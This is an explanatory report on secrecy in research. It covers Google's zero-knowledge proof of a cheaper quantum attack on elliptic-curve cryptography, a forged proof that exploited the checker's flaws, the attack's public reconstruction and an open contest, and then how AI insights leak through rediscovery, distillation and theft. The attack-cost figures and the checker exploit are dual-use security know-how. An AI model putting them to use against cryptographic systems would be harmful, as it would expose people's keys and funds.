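Tight controls could also do harm in an emergency. A University of Virginia researcher's post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked early in the outbreak. In January 2020 scientists posted the new virus's genome online, and vaccine developers around the world began work from it within days. Under a tiered system, someone would have had to decide just as quickly to give everyone access to the sequence of an unknown and dangerous human virus.

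## Can a result be proved without being revealed?

Readers of a redacted paper have to trust that the missing details support its claims, as they did with Arnon's paper on botulinum toxin. In March 2026, researchers at Google and several other institutions tried to remove the need for trust. They had found a way for a future quantum computer to break a common kind of encryption using far fewer computing resources. They kept the method secret but published a zero-knowledge proof that they had it. Two months later, a researcher in France published a method that worked about as well.

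### The attack and its cost

The method attacks elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography that protects web traffic, messaging apps and most cryptocurrencies. A bitcoin owner signs each payment with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An ordinary computer can't work back from the public key to the private one in any reasonable time. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could. Nobody has built one large enough yet, so researchers estimate how large it would have to be.

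Researchers who estimate the resources needed for a quantum attack mainly count logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the machine's error-corrected units of memory, each made up of hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive elementary operations, and their number largely determines how long the attack takes. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The most gate-efficient earlier design needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and roughly twice as many logical qubits as the new versions.

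The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack, about a twentieth of the previous figure. A fast machine that had done part of the work in advance could derive a private key from the public one in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect money while the owner was spending it.

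The team withheld its circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer carries out. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the main improvement, writes in his blog post *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he made the discovery around mid-2025 and meant to publish it, as he had published similar results before. He met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing", but does not say who objected. The proof was a compromise, and he writes that he needed little persuading because he had always wanted to publish such a proof.

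### Why publish only the cost?

The people who run vulnerable systems need to know what computing resources an attack would require so they can judge how soon they have to act. If they think it requires a far bigger machine than it does, they may put off replacing their cryptography until it is too late. But they don't need the attack's circuits. Replacements that resist quantum computers, known as post-quantum cryptography, already exist, and an engineer can install them without knowing how the attack works. An ordinary software flaw is different because a programmer usually has to see it to repair it.

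Babbush and colleagues described their approach as coordinated disclosure. An ordinary embargo lasts a few months, but people who find flaws in hardware or technical standards often wait longer because these take more time to fix. The team argued that elliptic-curve cryptography is at least as hard to fix. A cryptocurrency's users have to agree on any change, and some will never move their coins. About 1.7 million bitcoin are held at an old type of address that exposes the public key, and many of the owners have probably lost their private keys.

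In this adaptation, unlike in standard coordinated disclosure, the public hears about the danger immediately and nobody receives the details, because no maintainer could use them to write a repair. The team's argument also gives no date or event after which it would publish the circuits. The team thought it prudent to stop publishing details of improved quantum attacks in general. Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to do the same in Google's announcement of 31 March, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, and mentioned that they had engaged with the US government.

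The team needed to support its stated cost with evidence that sceptical strangers could check. A cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone can break it could do damage even if false.

### What the proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof can show that somebody ran a particular program on a secret input and got a particular result. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a toy example. A program adds two secret numbers and reports 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly but doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

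In Google's proof the secret input is a circuit, and the program is a checker whose code the team published. The circuit performs point addition, the step that accounts for most of the attack's cost. The checker works as follows:

1. It computes a hash of the circuit, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the circuit.
2. It uses the circuit itself to generate 9,024 test inputs, so that the team cannot pick easy ones.
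3. It simulates the circuit on every input and counts the qubits and gates.
4. It accepts the circuit only if every answer is correct and the counts are within the stated limits.

The circuit does not have to be perfect, because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions go wrong. The tests make a large error rate practically impossible to hide. If a circuit failed on more than 1 percent of inputs, its chance of passing would be at most:

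0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

That is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. The proof covers a single point addition, with at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates in one version and 2.1 million in the other. The full attack needs 28 point additions, which, with some overhead and rounding, gives the totals of 90 and 70 million gates. Readers can check that arithmetic because the rest of the attack follows published work. The figures for physical qubits and minutes are less certain because they depend on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof does not cover.

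The team acknowledged that the wording of the proof revealed two general features of its approach, but both were standard in earlier papers. It also pointed out the irony that anyone with a large enough quantum computer could forge the proof, because it relies on elliptic curves.

A zero-knowledge proof works only for a method or a piece of mathematics that a computer can check from beginning to end. A program can test a circuit, but no program could have confirmed Fermi's value for carbon, because that required a pile of graphite and a neutron source. The biosecurity board could not have asked for such a proof that a virus spreads between ferrets either.

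### The forged proof

About two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits published its own proof, which appeared to beat both of Google's circuits. It reported 1,164 qubits, fewer than half as many operations in total, and no Toffoli gates. Google's checker accepted the proof, which involved no discovery in quantum computing. Keegan Ryan, a researcher at Trail of Bits, had found flaws in the checker that let him hide gates from the count and use operations that no quantum computer could perform.

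An expert would have dismissed a count of zero, but the same trick could have produced a believable number. Someone trying to frighten cryptocurrency investors could have "proved" a breakthrough that did not exist. Google fixed the flaws and issued new proofs for the same circuits. Trail of Bits says the scientific claims were unaffected, because nothing suggested that Google's own circuits had exploited the flaws. During those two weeks, however, sceptics who relied on the proof still had to trust the team to be honest.

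Ryan concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust rather than remove it. Instead of trusting experts in quantum computing, readers have to trust programming languages, proof software and the people who review them. He found the flaws only because Google had published its checker with thorough documentation. The team had kept one thing secret and published the rest, and the published part improved as a result.

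### Two months to reconstruction

Some people expected the secret to be short-lived. In a blog post that week, *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wondered how much the secrecy would help, since other groups might quickly find a smaller circuit once they knew one existed. A reader commented that something similar had happened in 2017, when researchers announced an attack on a conventional system without the details and somebody else worked it out within a week.

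On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a cryptographer at the Inria research institute in Rennes, published circuits that need almost the same resources, along with his code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026). He wrote that he was following earlier work, which aimed to make results fully reproducible, and that fully discussing the case for secrecy was beyond the paper's scope. The table compares the resources needed for one point addition.

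| Version | Google: logical qubits | Google: Toffoli gates | Schrottenloher: logical qubits | Schrottenloher: Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits use about 1.5 percent more qubits and roughly a tenth fewer gates than the figures Google gave. Those figures are upper limits, so Google's circuits may be slightly better than the table suggests. Some details of the two designs differ, but Gidney confirmed that the key ideas were the same. The reconstruction removed any remaining doubt about the proof, because anyone can now test a circuit of this size directly.

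### The open contest

By then a public contest to improve the attack was already under way. Eigen Labs, a blockchain company, had launched ECDSA.Fail on 30 May. Contestants submitted circuits for point addition, and a program scored each one by multiplying its number of qubits by its average number of Toffoli gates. Lower scores were better. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than 100 people took part, many using AI agents to write and test changes, and that they produced more than 400 accepted submissions in about eight weeks. Every accepted circuit was public, so the next contestant could start from it.

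| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest's starting point | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
| Google's version with fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.10 million | 2.99 billion |
| Contest's best on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| The same circuit, adapted for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |
| A later contest circuit | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |

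The best score on 26 July was half of Google's, but the two are not strictly comparable because the contest's task was easier: the point to add was known in advance. In a real attack, the circuit has to look that point up during the computation, and adapting the winning circuit to do so raised its gate count by about 30 percent.

Contestants could also influence their own tests. The test inputs depend on the circuit's hash, so contestants could keep changing a part of the circuit that does nothing until they got inputs that the circuit passed. The winning circuit failed on about 0.2 percent of 100,000 fresh inputs. That is a low rate, and Google's circuits are approximate too, but nobody outside Google can run the same test on them. Long and colleagues therefore do not claim that their circuit is better in every respect. Even the adapted version is well below both of Google's limits, so the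 improvement is probably real.

In a follow-up paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) warn against crediting the AI agents, because the contest's record "does not isolate an agent advantage". Contestants chose their own tools and budgets, many attempts remained private, and no comparable group worked without agents.

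The agents did not find the hidden technique either. It appeared in submissions only after Schrottenloher had published it. The contest was then a few days old and had few participants, so this is weak evidence on whether agents could have found it with more time. Once the technique was public, the agents quickly adopted and refined it. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*, a trade press report, says that by 2 June contest submissions had already beaten Google's score by 8.4 percent.

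### Why the secret came out so quickly

Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. Four months before the announcement, his team had published a paper on a different quantum algorithm, explaining a technique that the hidden circuits also used. The same building blocks appear throughout quantum computing, so improving one circuit tends to improve others. To protect the circuits, the team would have had to withhold the earlier paper too. Schrottenloher's paper credits its main idea to that earlier work.

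This makes the episode a poor test of how long a well-kept secret would last. But Gidney thinks this secret would have come out soon even without the clue, for reasons that apply more widely. The announcement drew attention to a tiny field, and he estimates that such publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Under the simple model of rediscovery, that increase would cut a secret's expected life to a hundredth, but the real effect must be smaller because most newcomers would not be able to find it.

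Like Wiener, he thinks knowing a solution exists helps people find it, and Google's proof is about the strongest possible evidence that one exists. Flerov's only evidence was a gap in the journals, but anyone who read Google's paper learned which problem to work on and how good the answer was, and had mathematical evidence that the answer was real.

The dates fit this explanation. The paper with the clue had been public for four months before the announcement, and nobody had published the hidden result. Someone published it two months after the announcement. A single case is weak evidence, since chance could easily produce the same timing.

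The proof may have helped the attackers' side in another way that Gidney does not discuss. Strangers can verify a secret circuit only if the team publishes a program that checks circuits, and that program is also very useful to anyone searching for a better circuit. According to EtherWorld, the ECDSA.Fail contest used the checker that Google built for its proof. Long and colleagues list easy, reliable checking among the conditions that made the contest work.

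Gidney's last objection is that a proof identifies the people who hold the secret, so everyone knows exactly whom to threaten or bribe. This mattered little in 2026, when no machine could run the circuits, but he thinks publishing such a proof would be idiotic once a machine could.

### Were they right to withhold the circuits?

Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly." Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who co-wrote the Google paper with Gidney, was harsher. EtherWorld quotes him as calling the episode "academic censorship with ZK" (zero-knowledge). Drake also co-wrote the paper on the contest.

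The main argument for secrecy was that it would keep the circuits from attackers while others replaced their cryptography. Replacing it will take years. Google is aiming for 2029, and a draft from the US standards agency NIST would allow the vulnerable methods through 2035. Ivezic (2026), in *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper*, puts the public record for verified logical qubits at about 96, while the attack needs more than 1,100. Ivezic sells advice on quantum security, but the gap is so large that the exact figure hardly matters. No known attacker could have used the circuits in April or May of 2026, so keeping them secret then protected almost nobody.

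The original case is stronger if a suitable machine could arrive soon. Gidney puts the chance of one within years at between 10 and 50 percent. Drake gives 10 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2032. On such a timetable, hiding the circuits until 2030 would have been valuable. But the more valuable the secret, the more effort rivals and governments would put into reconstructing it, and they could try with only published papers and computers.

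Two months of secrecy also did little harm. Defenders got their warning on the first day, and open research continued. Trail of Bits mentions another group that released a space-saving design, with its code, within days of Google's announcement. In November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) could cite Google's paper, Schrottenloher's and the contest's.

A longer silence would have been more harmful, because a withheld circuit gives defenders only an upper limit on the resources an attack needs, and they also want to know how much further that limit could fall. The contest halved Google's score for point addition in eight weeks, so a bank still planning around the March figures would have overestimated what an attacker needed. Open research gave this information to defenders and attackers at the same time.

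On balance, Gidney is right about this result. Its main ingredient was already in print, anyone with the right training could repeat the work, and the danger was too distant for a short delay to help. The cryptographers Aaronson consulted in March had reached the same view. He had been reminded of Frisch and Peierls's unpublished 1940 calculation, but the cryptographers told him that the answer is "you publish" and that their field had decades of experience with this question.

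Frisch and Peierls also withheld something different, the conclusion that a bomb was feasible. Google hid its procedure but had to publish the equivalent conclusion, because it wanted people to replace their cryptography and they would not do so without a reason. A finding that has to serve as a public warning can't be kept as secret as the 1940 memorandum was.

### Committing to a secret

A simpler tool, called a commitment, lets researchers show later that they already knew something, without convincing anyone of it now. They publish a hash of their findings, and when they release the text, anyone can check that its hash matches. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that Robert Hooke did much the same in the seventeenth century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram of a Latin phrase and gave the solution two years later.

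Anthropic (2026) uses commitments for software flaws that its AI models have found. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. An entry starts as a hash and a date. After the company reports the flaw to the software's maintainer, the entry also shows the flaw's severity. The software's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure window closes.

A commitment shows much less than Google's proof, because a reader who sees a hash can't tell whether the flaw behind it is real. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed about 94 percent, and Anthropic reports some other findings to maintainers without this check. But a hash also gives a rival much less to work with. Google named the problem it had solved, whereas a ledger entry doesn't reveal which program to examine.

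A commitment can reveal its secret if the secret is short. If Fermi had published a hash of only his carbon value, 3.0 millibarns, anybody could have hashed every plausible number until one matched. The usual remedy is to add random text to the secret before hashing it, so that this kind of guessing no longer works.

The secrecy in Anthropic's ledger also has a clearer purpose than the secrecy around the quantum circuits. The details go to a maintainer who can use them to fix the flaw, and publication follows. But when Anthropic first described what its Claude Mythos Preview model had found, more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched. By November the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent. A hash does not stop someone else from finding one of the remaining flaws before it is patched.

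## Which AI discoveries could be withheld, and how do they spread?

Anthropic's ledger hides flaws in other people's software. AI developers also make discoveries about AI itself, and they could try to hide a model's weights, an algorithmic insight, a way to draw out a capability, or the fact that the capability exists. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Drawing out a capability, which researchers call elicitation, means getting a finished model to do something it could already potentially do, for example by rewording the request or giving it tools.

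Hiding one kind of information about an AI model does not hide the others. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, but every customer sees what the model can do. Customers may also find abilities that the company missed, and a rival can train its own model on the model's answers. If the company publishes the weights, engineers can work out the model's basic design from them, but not most of the steps that produced the model.

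Sometimes a model has a capability that even its developer doesn't know how to draw out. In 2022, researchers at Google published chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps. This can make existing models much better at reasoning problems without changing their weights. A company that has already published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies when somebody makes a discovery like this.

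| What the developer hides | Typical form | How outsiders can still get it, or something equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A very large file | Training a similar model with known methods |
| Algorithmic insight | Anything from a sentence to a large body of code | Rediscovering it, or hearing about it from staff |
| Elicitation method | A prompt or a small program | Experimenting with the model |
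| Existence fact | One sentence | Using the model, or reading its test scores |

### RAND's framework for algorithmic insights

The insights are the hardest of these to define. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, include techniques that improve efficiency, performance or any other desirable feature, but exclude weights, raw data, computing hardware and general knowledge that is already public. They sort insights by the stage at which developers use them:

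- Training insights include new model designs, better ways to clean data, and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power.
- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more helpful.
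- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable. They include elicitation methods such as chain-of-thought prompting.

An insight can be a measurement, an idea or a method. A scaling law is a measurement, and only laboratories that can afford many training runs can repeat it. A new model design may be an idea that a researcher could explain in a short conversation. A complete training pipeline is a method, and it may take tens of thousands of lines of code.

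An insight's size, access, medium and observability affect how hard it is to protect. A small insight is harder to protect because one person can memorise it. Access is how many employees need the insight for their work. The medium is where it is recorded, which may be in code, documents, slides and people's memories at once. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. Transferability and shelf life affect an insight's value to a rival. Transferability is how well it works on other models and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage before somebody else finds it or something better replaces it.

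Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the easiest to convey, and workshop participants said an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could give one away. Like an existence fact, such an insight is easy to pass on, and its owner can't change it after it leaks.

This finding rests on examples and expert opinion rather than a count of insights. RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten through written exercises, and interviewed eight people. Most specialised in security and only one had expertise in AI research, so the group was better qualified to judge how information leaks than how useful a given insight would be to a rival.

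The team listed 44 routes of loss in nine broad classes, including software intrusion, surveillance, physical access, compromised suppliers and the recruitment or deception of staff. The experts worried most about people, especially employees who reveal something by accident. They thought even an amateur could exploit several routes, mainly because of the developer's own mistakes.

### Five levels of protection

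RAND defines five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The levels for insights add to whatever protection a developer gives its weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it asks of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic security that staff hardly notice |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
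| 3 | Ten experts with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, screening and monitoring of staff |
| 4 | A state-backed operation with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Limits on travel and remote work, and review of publications and social media use |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, vetted staff, no remote work on the insights, perhaps housing on site |

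Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who works on training data and needs a result from the team that designs the training process. At level 1 she can open that team's files. At level 3 she gets a summary that leaves out the technique, and the system logs the transfer. At level 4 two people must approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark so that investigators could trace a leak to her copy. At level 5 she does not know who works on the other team. An administrator passes on her request, and the answer comes back on a physical storage device.

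Each level reduces what an attacker who has broken into Dr Chen's account can learn, but it also reduces what Dr Chen can learn. Wiener saw the same problem in wartime mathematics. It may be worse in AI, because researchers often need to combine findings about data, model design and training. RAND's experts mostly agreed that the highest levels would be expensive but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. The framework deliberately leaves it to developers to decide which insights to protect.

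### The transformer and reasoning models

Two well-known insights show how much these properties can vary. The first is the transformer, the model design behind most large language models, which Google researchers published in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language models mostly worked through a text one word at a time, while a transformer processes all the words together, which suits chips that do many calculations at once, and lets each word draw information from the others.

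A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Its developer trains it by trial and error, rewarding chains that lead to correct answers. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning and did not publish a full account of the training method.

| Property | Transformer | Reasoning models |
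|---|---|---|
| Size | Small enough to explain in a conversation | The concept fits in a sentence, but a working recipe is longer |
| Access | Anyone who writes the model's code | The training team for the recipe, every user for the concept |
| Medium | Papers, code, weights, memory | The same, plus training tasks and records of failed attempts |
| Observability | Hard to see in the answers, plain in published weights | The concept is obvious, the recipe mostly hidden |
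| Transferability | Very high, including to images and proteins | High, given a strong model to start from |
| Shelf life | Still in wide use in 2026 | About four months before a rival published a comparable model |

Google never tried to hide the transformer, so its shelf life shows only that it remained useful. If Google had tried, the secret might have lasted longer than o1's, because users could not have recognised the design from the model's answers. But Google would have had to stop its researchers from publishing the design, keep the weights private and hope that none of them left.

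OpenAI could not sell a reasoning model without revealing that such models work. It could hide only how it built the model, so its rivals, much like readers of Google's paper on quantum circuits, knew the result was possible but not how to achieve it.

### What laboratories publish

Leading companies now publish much less about their models than Google did in 2017. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 gave the model's test scores but not its size, design, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. In an interview from around the end of 2023 on ChinaTalk, a China and technology newsletter and podcast, a speaker described research at the large laboratories as "closed-door". The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and could delay "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

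Nobody outside these companies can tell how many papers they hold back, or why. The same review may cover papers that would help a terrorist and papers that would help a competitor, which the company has a commercial reason to withhold. The restrictions are therefore good evidence that companies can keep papers out of print, but weak evidence that they can identify the dangerous ones.

They also make the exchange of ideas one-sided, because the big laboratories can use what others publish without sharing as much in return. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, these laboratories still follow the academic literature and can copy open rivals.

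### GPT-2 and the cost of copying

In February 2019, before companies routinely hid their methods, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It said it would not release the full model's weights yet because people might use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. It published a paper on the model and released a much smaller version, followed by larger ones in stages. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full weights in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

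OpenAI kept GPT-2's weights private for nine months, but graduates had trained a rough equivalent after six. They did not need to rediscover anything, since the paper described the design and others had already published the transformer. OpenAI had withheld only the trained weights, and the $50,000 needed to train a substitute was not much of an obstacle. Withholding the weights of a current model would protect it for longer, because training one costs vastly more.

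### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI kept the weights and training method of its reasoning model o1 secret but revealed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1's debut. In January 2025 it published the weights of the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, and a paper explaining the training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Several other laboratories also produced reasoning models within months.

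Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory succeeds, the others know the goal is reachable, as with Wiener's existence facts. Another example is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

DeepSeek also had a head start that the four-month gap does not include. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. DeepSeek may have learned from the o1 announcement which of its existing projects to expand. This head start makes independent rediscovery a plausible explanation for R1, but it also makes the gap weak evidence of how long a laboratory without one would have needed.

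### How far behind are rivals in 2026?

Researchers have since measured many such gaps, mostly by comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The lag is the time since the best closed model was about as capable as the best open one is now. Epoch AI measured this lag for each day from January to late May 2026, using an index that combines many tests, and found an average of four months. It said an open model had caught up if the closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the average lag was six months.

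Government evaluators have made similar comparisons. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in AISI's tests of models from most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has more recent figures.

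| Source and date | What was compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many abilities, since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many abilities, January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
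| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro seemed about two months behind. CAISI included private tests, which developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post, uses 17 sets of tests and finds the same pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It finds that the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1.

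The lag also varies by skill. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models.

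Most of the evidence fits a lag of about four to eight months. Defenders with access to closed models have roughly that long to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The true lag may be longer, because these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, and companies sometimes keep their best models private.

### Why the lag is not the lifetime of a secret

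The lag of four to eight months runs from a model's release to the release of a rival model that matches its scores, so it doesn't measure how long an AI insight stays secret. The secret begins when a laboratory makes the discovery, which may be long before it releases a model, and ends when a rival learns the insight. The rival then has to train a model, and Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long that takes. At that length, a rival whose model came out four months after the original would have had only one month after the original's release to work out the insight. A rival can also match a model's scores without ever finding the insight behind them.

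Differences in computing power could produce a similar lag even if there were no secrets at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms make computing power about three times as productive each year, and that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold. Together these multiply effective computing power by 15 a year. If a rival knows every insight immediately and grows at the same rate, but has less computing power, then:

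Lag in years = log(computing gap) / log(15)

A tenfold gap in computing power gives a lag of about ten months, and a threefold gap gives about five. Computing power could therefore explain much of the measured lag of four to eight months, so secrets are unlikely to hold rivals back for years, at least on average. The growth rates are rough, and some rivals catch up faster than the formula predicts. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the computing power of OpenAI's GPT-5. It came within two points of GPT-5 on the index in less than six months, while the formula predicts nearly eleven. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but Moonshot may also have had help that the formula ignores, such as GPT-5's published answers or better training data.

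An average can also hide exceptions. One insight might leak within a week, while another stays secret for years because rivals can reach the same scores without it. As with government cryptography, outsiders can't count the insights that remain secret.

### How insights reach other laboratories

A rival can catch up by rediscovering the insight independently, hiring people who know it, stealing it, or training on another model's answers. These routes call for different defences, but test scores alone can't show which one a rival used.

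Rediscovery is easiest to recognise when the rival publishes its work, as DeepSeek did with R1. Schrottenloher's quantum circuits were an even clearer case, because Gidney could compare them with the hidden ones. Two companies that both keep their methods secret never compare them, so outsiders can't tell whether the methods are the same.

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Even if they share no documents, they know which approaches failed, which can save the new employer months of experiments. Epoch AI notes that people move in both directions between the richest laboratories and smaller ones, so the flow of knowledge is less one-sided than it might seem. Nobody can measure this flow well, because hiring announcements don't show what new employees tell their colleagues.

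A developer can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which is often called distillation. This can pass on a capability without revealing the insight behind it. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

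Distillation seems to pass on some skills much better than others. DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, on R1's answers. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97 percent, but only 34 percent on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72 percent. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a laboratory needs severalfold, but not tenfold across a broad range of abilities.

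A model that does well on familiar tests and badly on new ones might therefore have learned from a rival's answers. But tuning the model for the public tests would produce the same pattern. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that distillation can explain at most a small part of Kimi K3's performance. He gives more credit to Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and design. His judgement is informed, but he could not see Moonshot's training records.

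MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They would presumably need fewer experiments if they were receiving all of their rivals' insights. But they might still need some to adapt borrowed techniques to their own models, so this is only indirect evidence that the flow of insights is incomplete.

### Theft cases

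Court cases give the most direct evidence of attempted theft. An indictment announced by the Justice Department in March 2024 alleged that a Google engineer had copied AI trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies.

An FBI investigation of a recorder hidden at OpenAI led to an engineer's arrest on 9 October 2026. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials described the device as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement, OpenAI staff found it around 30 September in an executive conference room that the engineer had no authority to enter. OpenAI determined that it had been installed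 about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. The engineer is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, but is presumed innocent and, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng, has pleaded not guilty.

OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). But a recorder in a meeting room could be a good way to steal a short insight, even though it would be a poor way to steal weights. If the allegation is true, the case fits RAND's warning about conversations. It does not show that an insight reached a rival, and no public evidence connects it to any competing model.

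Two cases also can't show how common theft is. Prosecutors only charge people who get caught, and a company may prefer to deal with an incident quietly. If an uncaught thief gave a rival a useful idea, the only trace might be a slightly shorter lag, which would look just like rediscovery.

### Does computing power limit who can use a leaked insight?

A thief who gets a model's weights can run the model immediately, given suitable hardware, but an insight must first be built into a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a hypothetical rival that learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication. The rival would have gained no finished model, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. An insight can therefore be worth more than any single set of weights, but only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to use it.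 Someone without these could still sell it to a richer buyer.

Insights about large training runs are hard to use without a lot of computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Some insights also help richer laboratories more. The transformer's advantage, for example, grows with the size of the training run. A laboratory can need much more money than its reported training costs suggest. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, but this excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware.

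A laboratory with little computing power would also struggle to tell which leaked ideas were worth using. Many techniques look promising in small models but fail in large ones, and leading companies use most of their research computing to find out which ones work. An outsider who learned of an idea would have to repeat the full-scale test, which few others could run, unless the result had leaked too. A company that wanted to protect a training insight might therefore gain more by hiding its experimental results than by hiding the idea, which other researchers may already have had.

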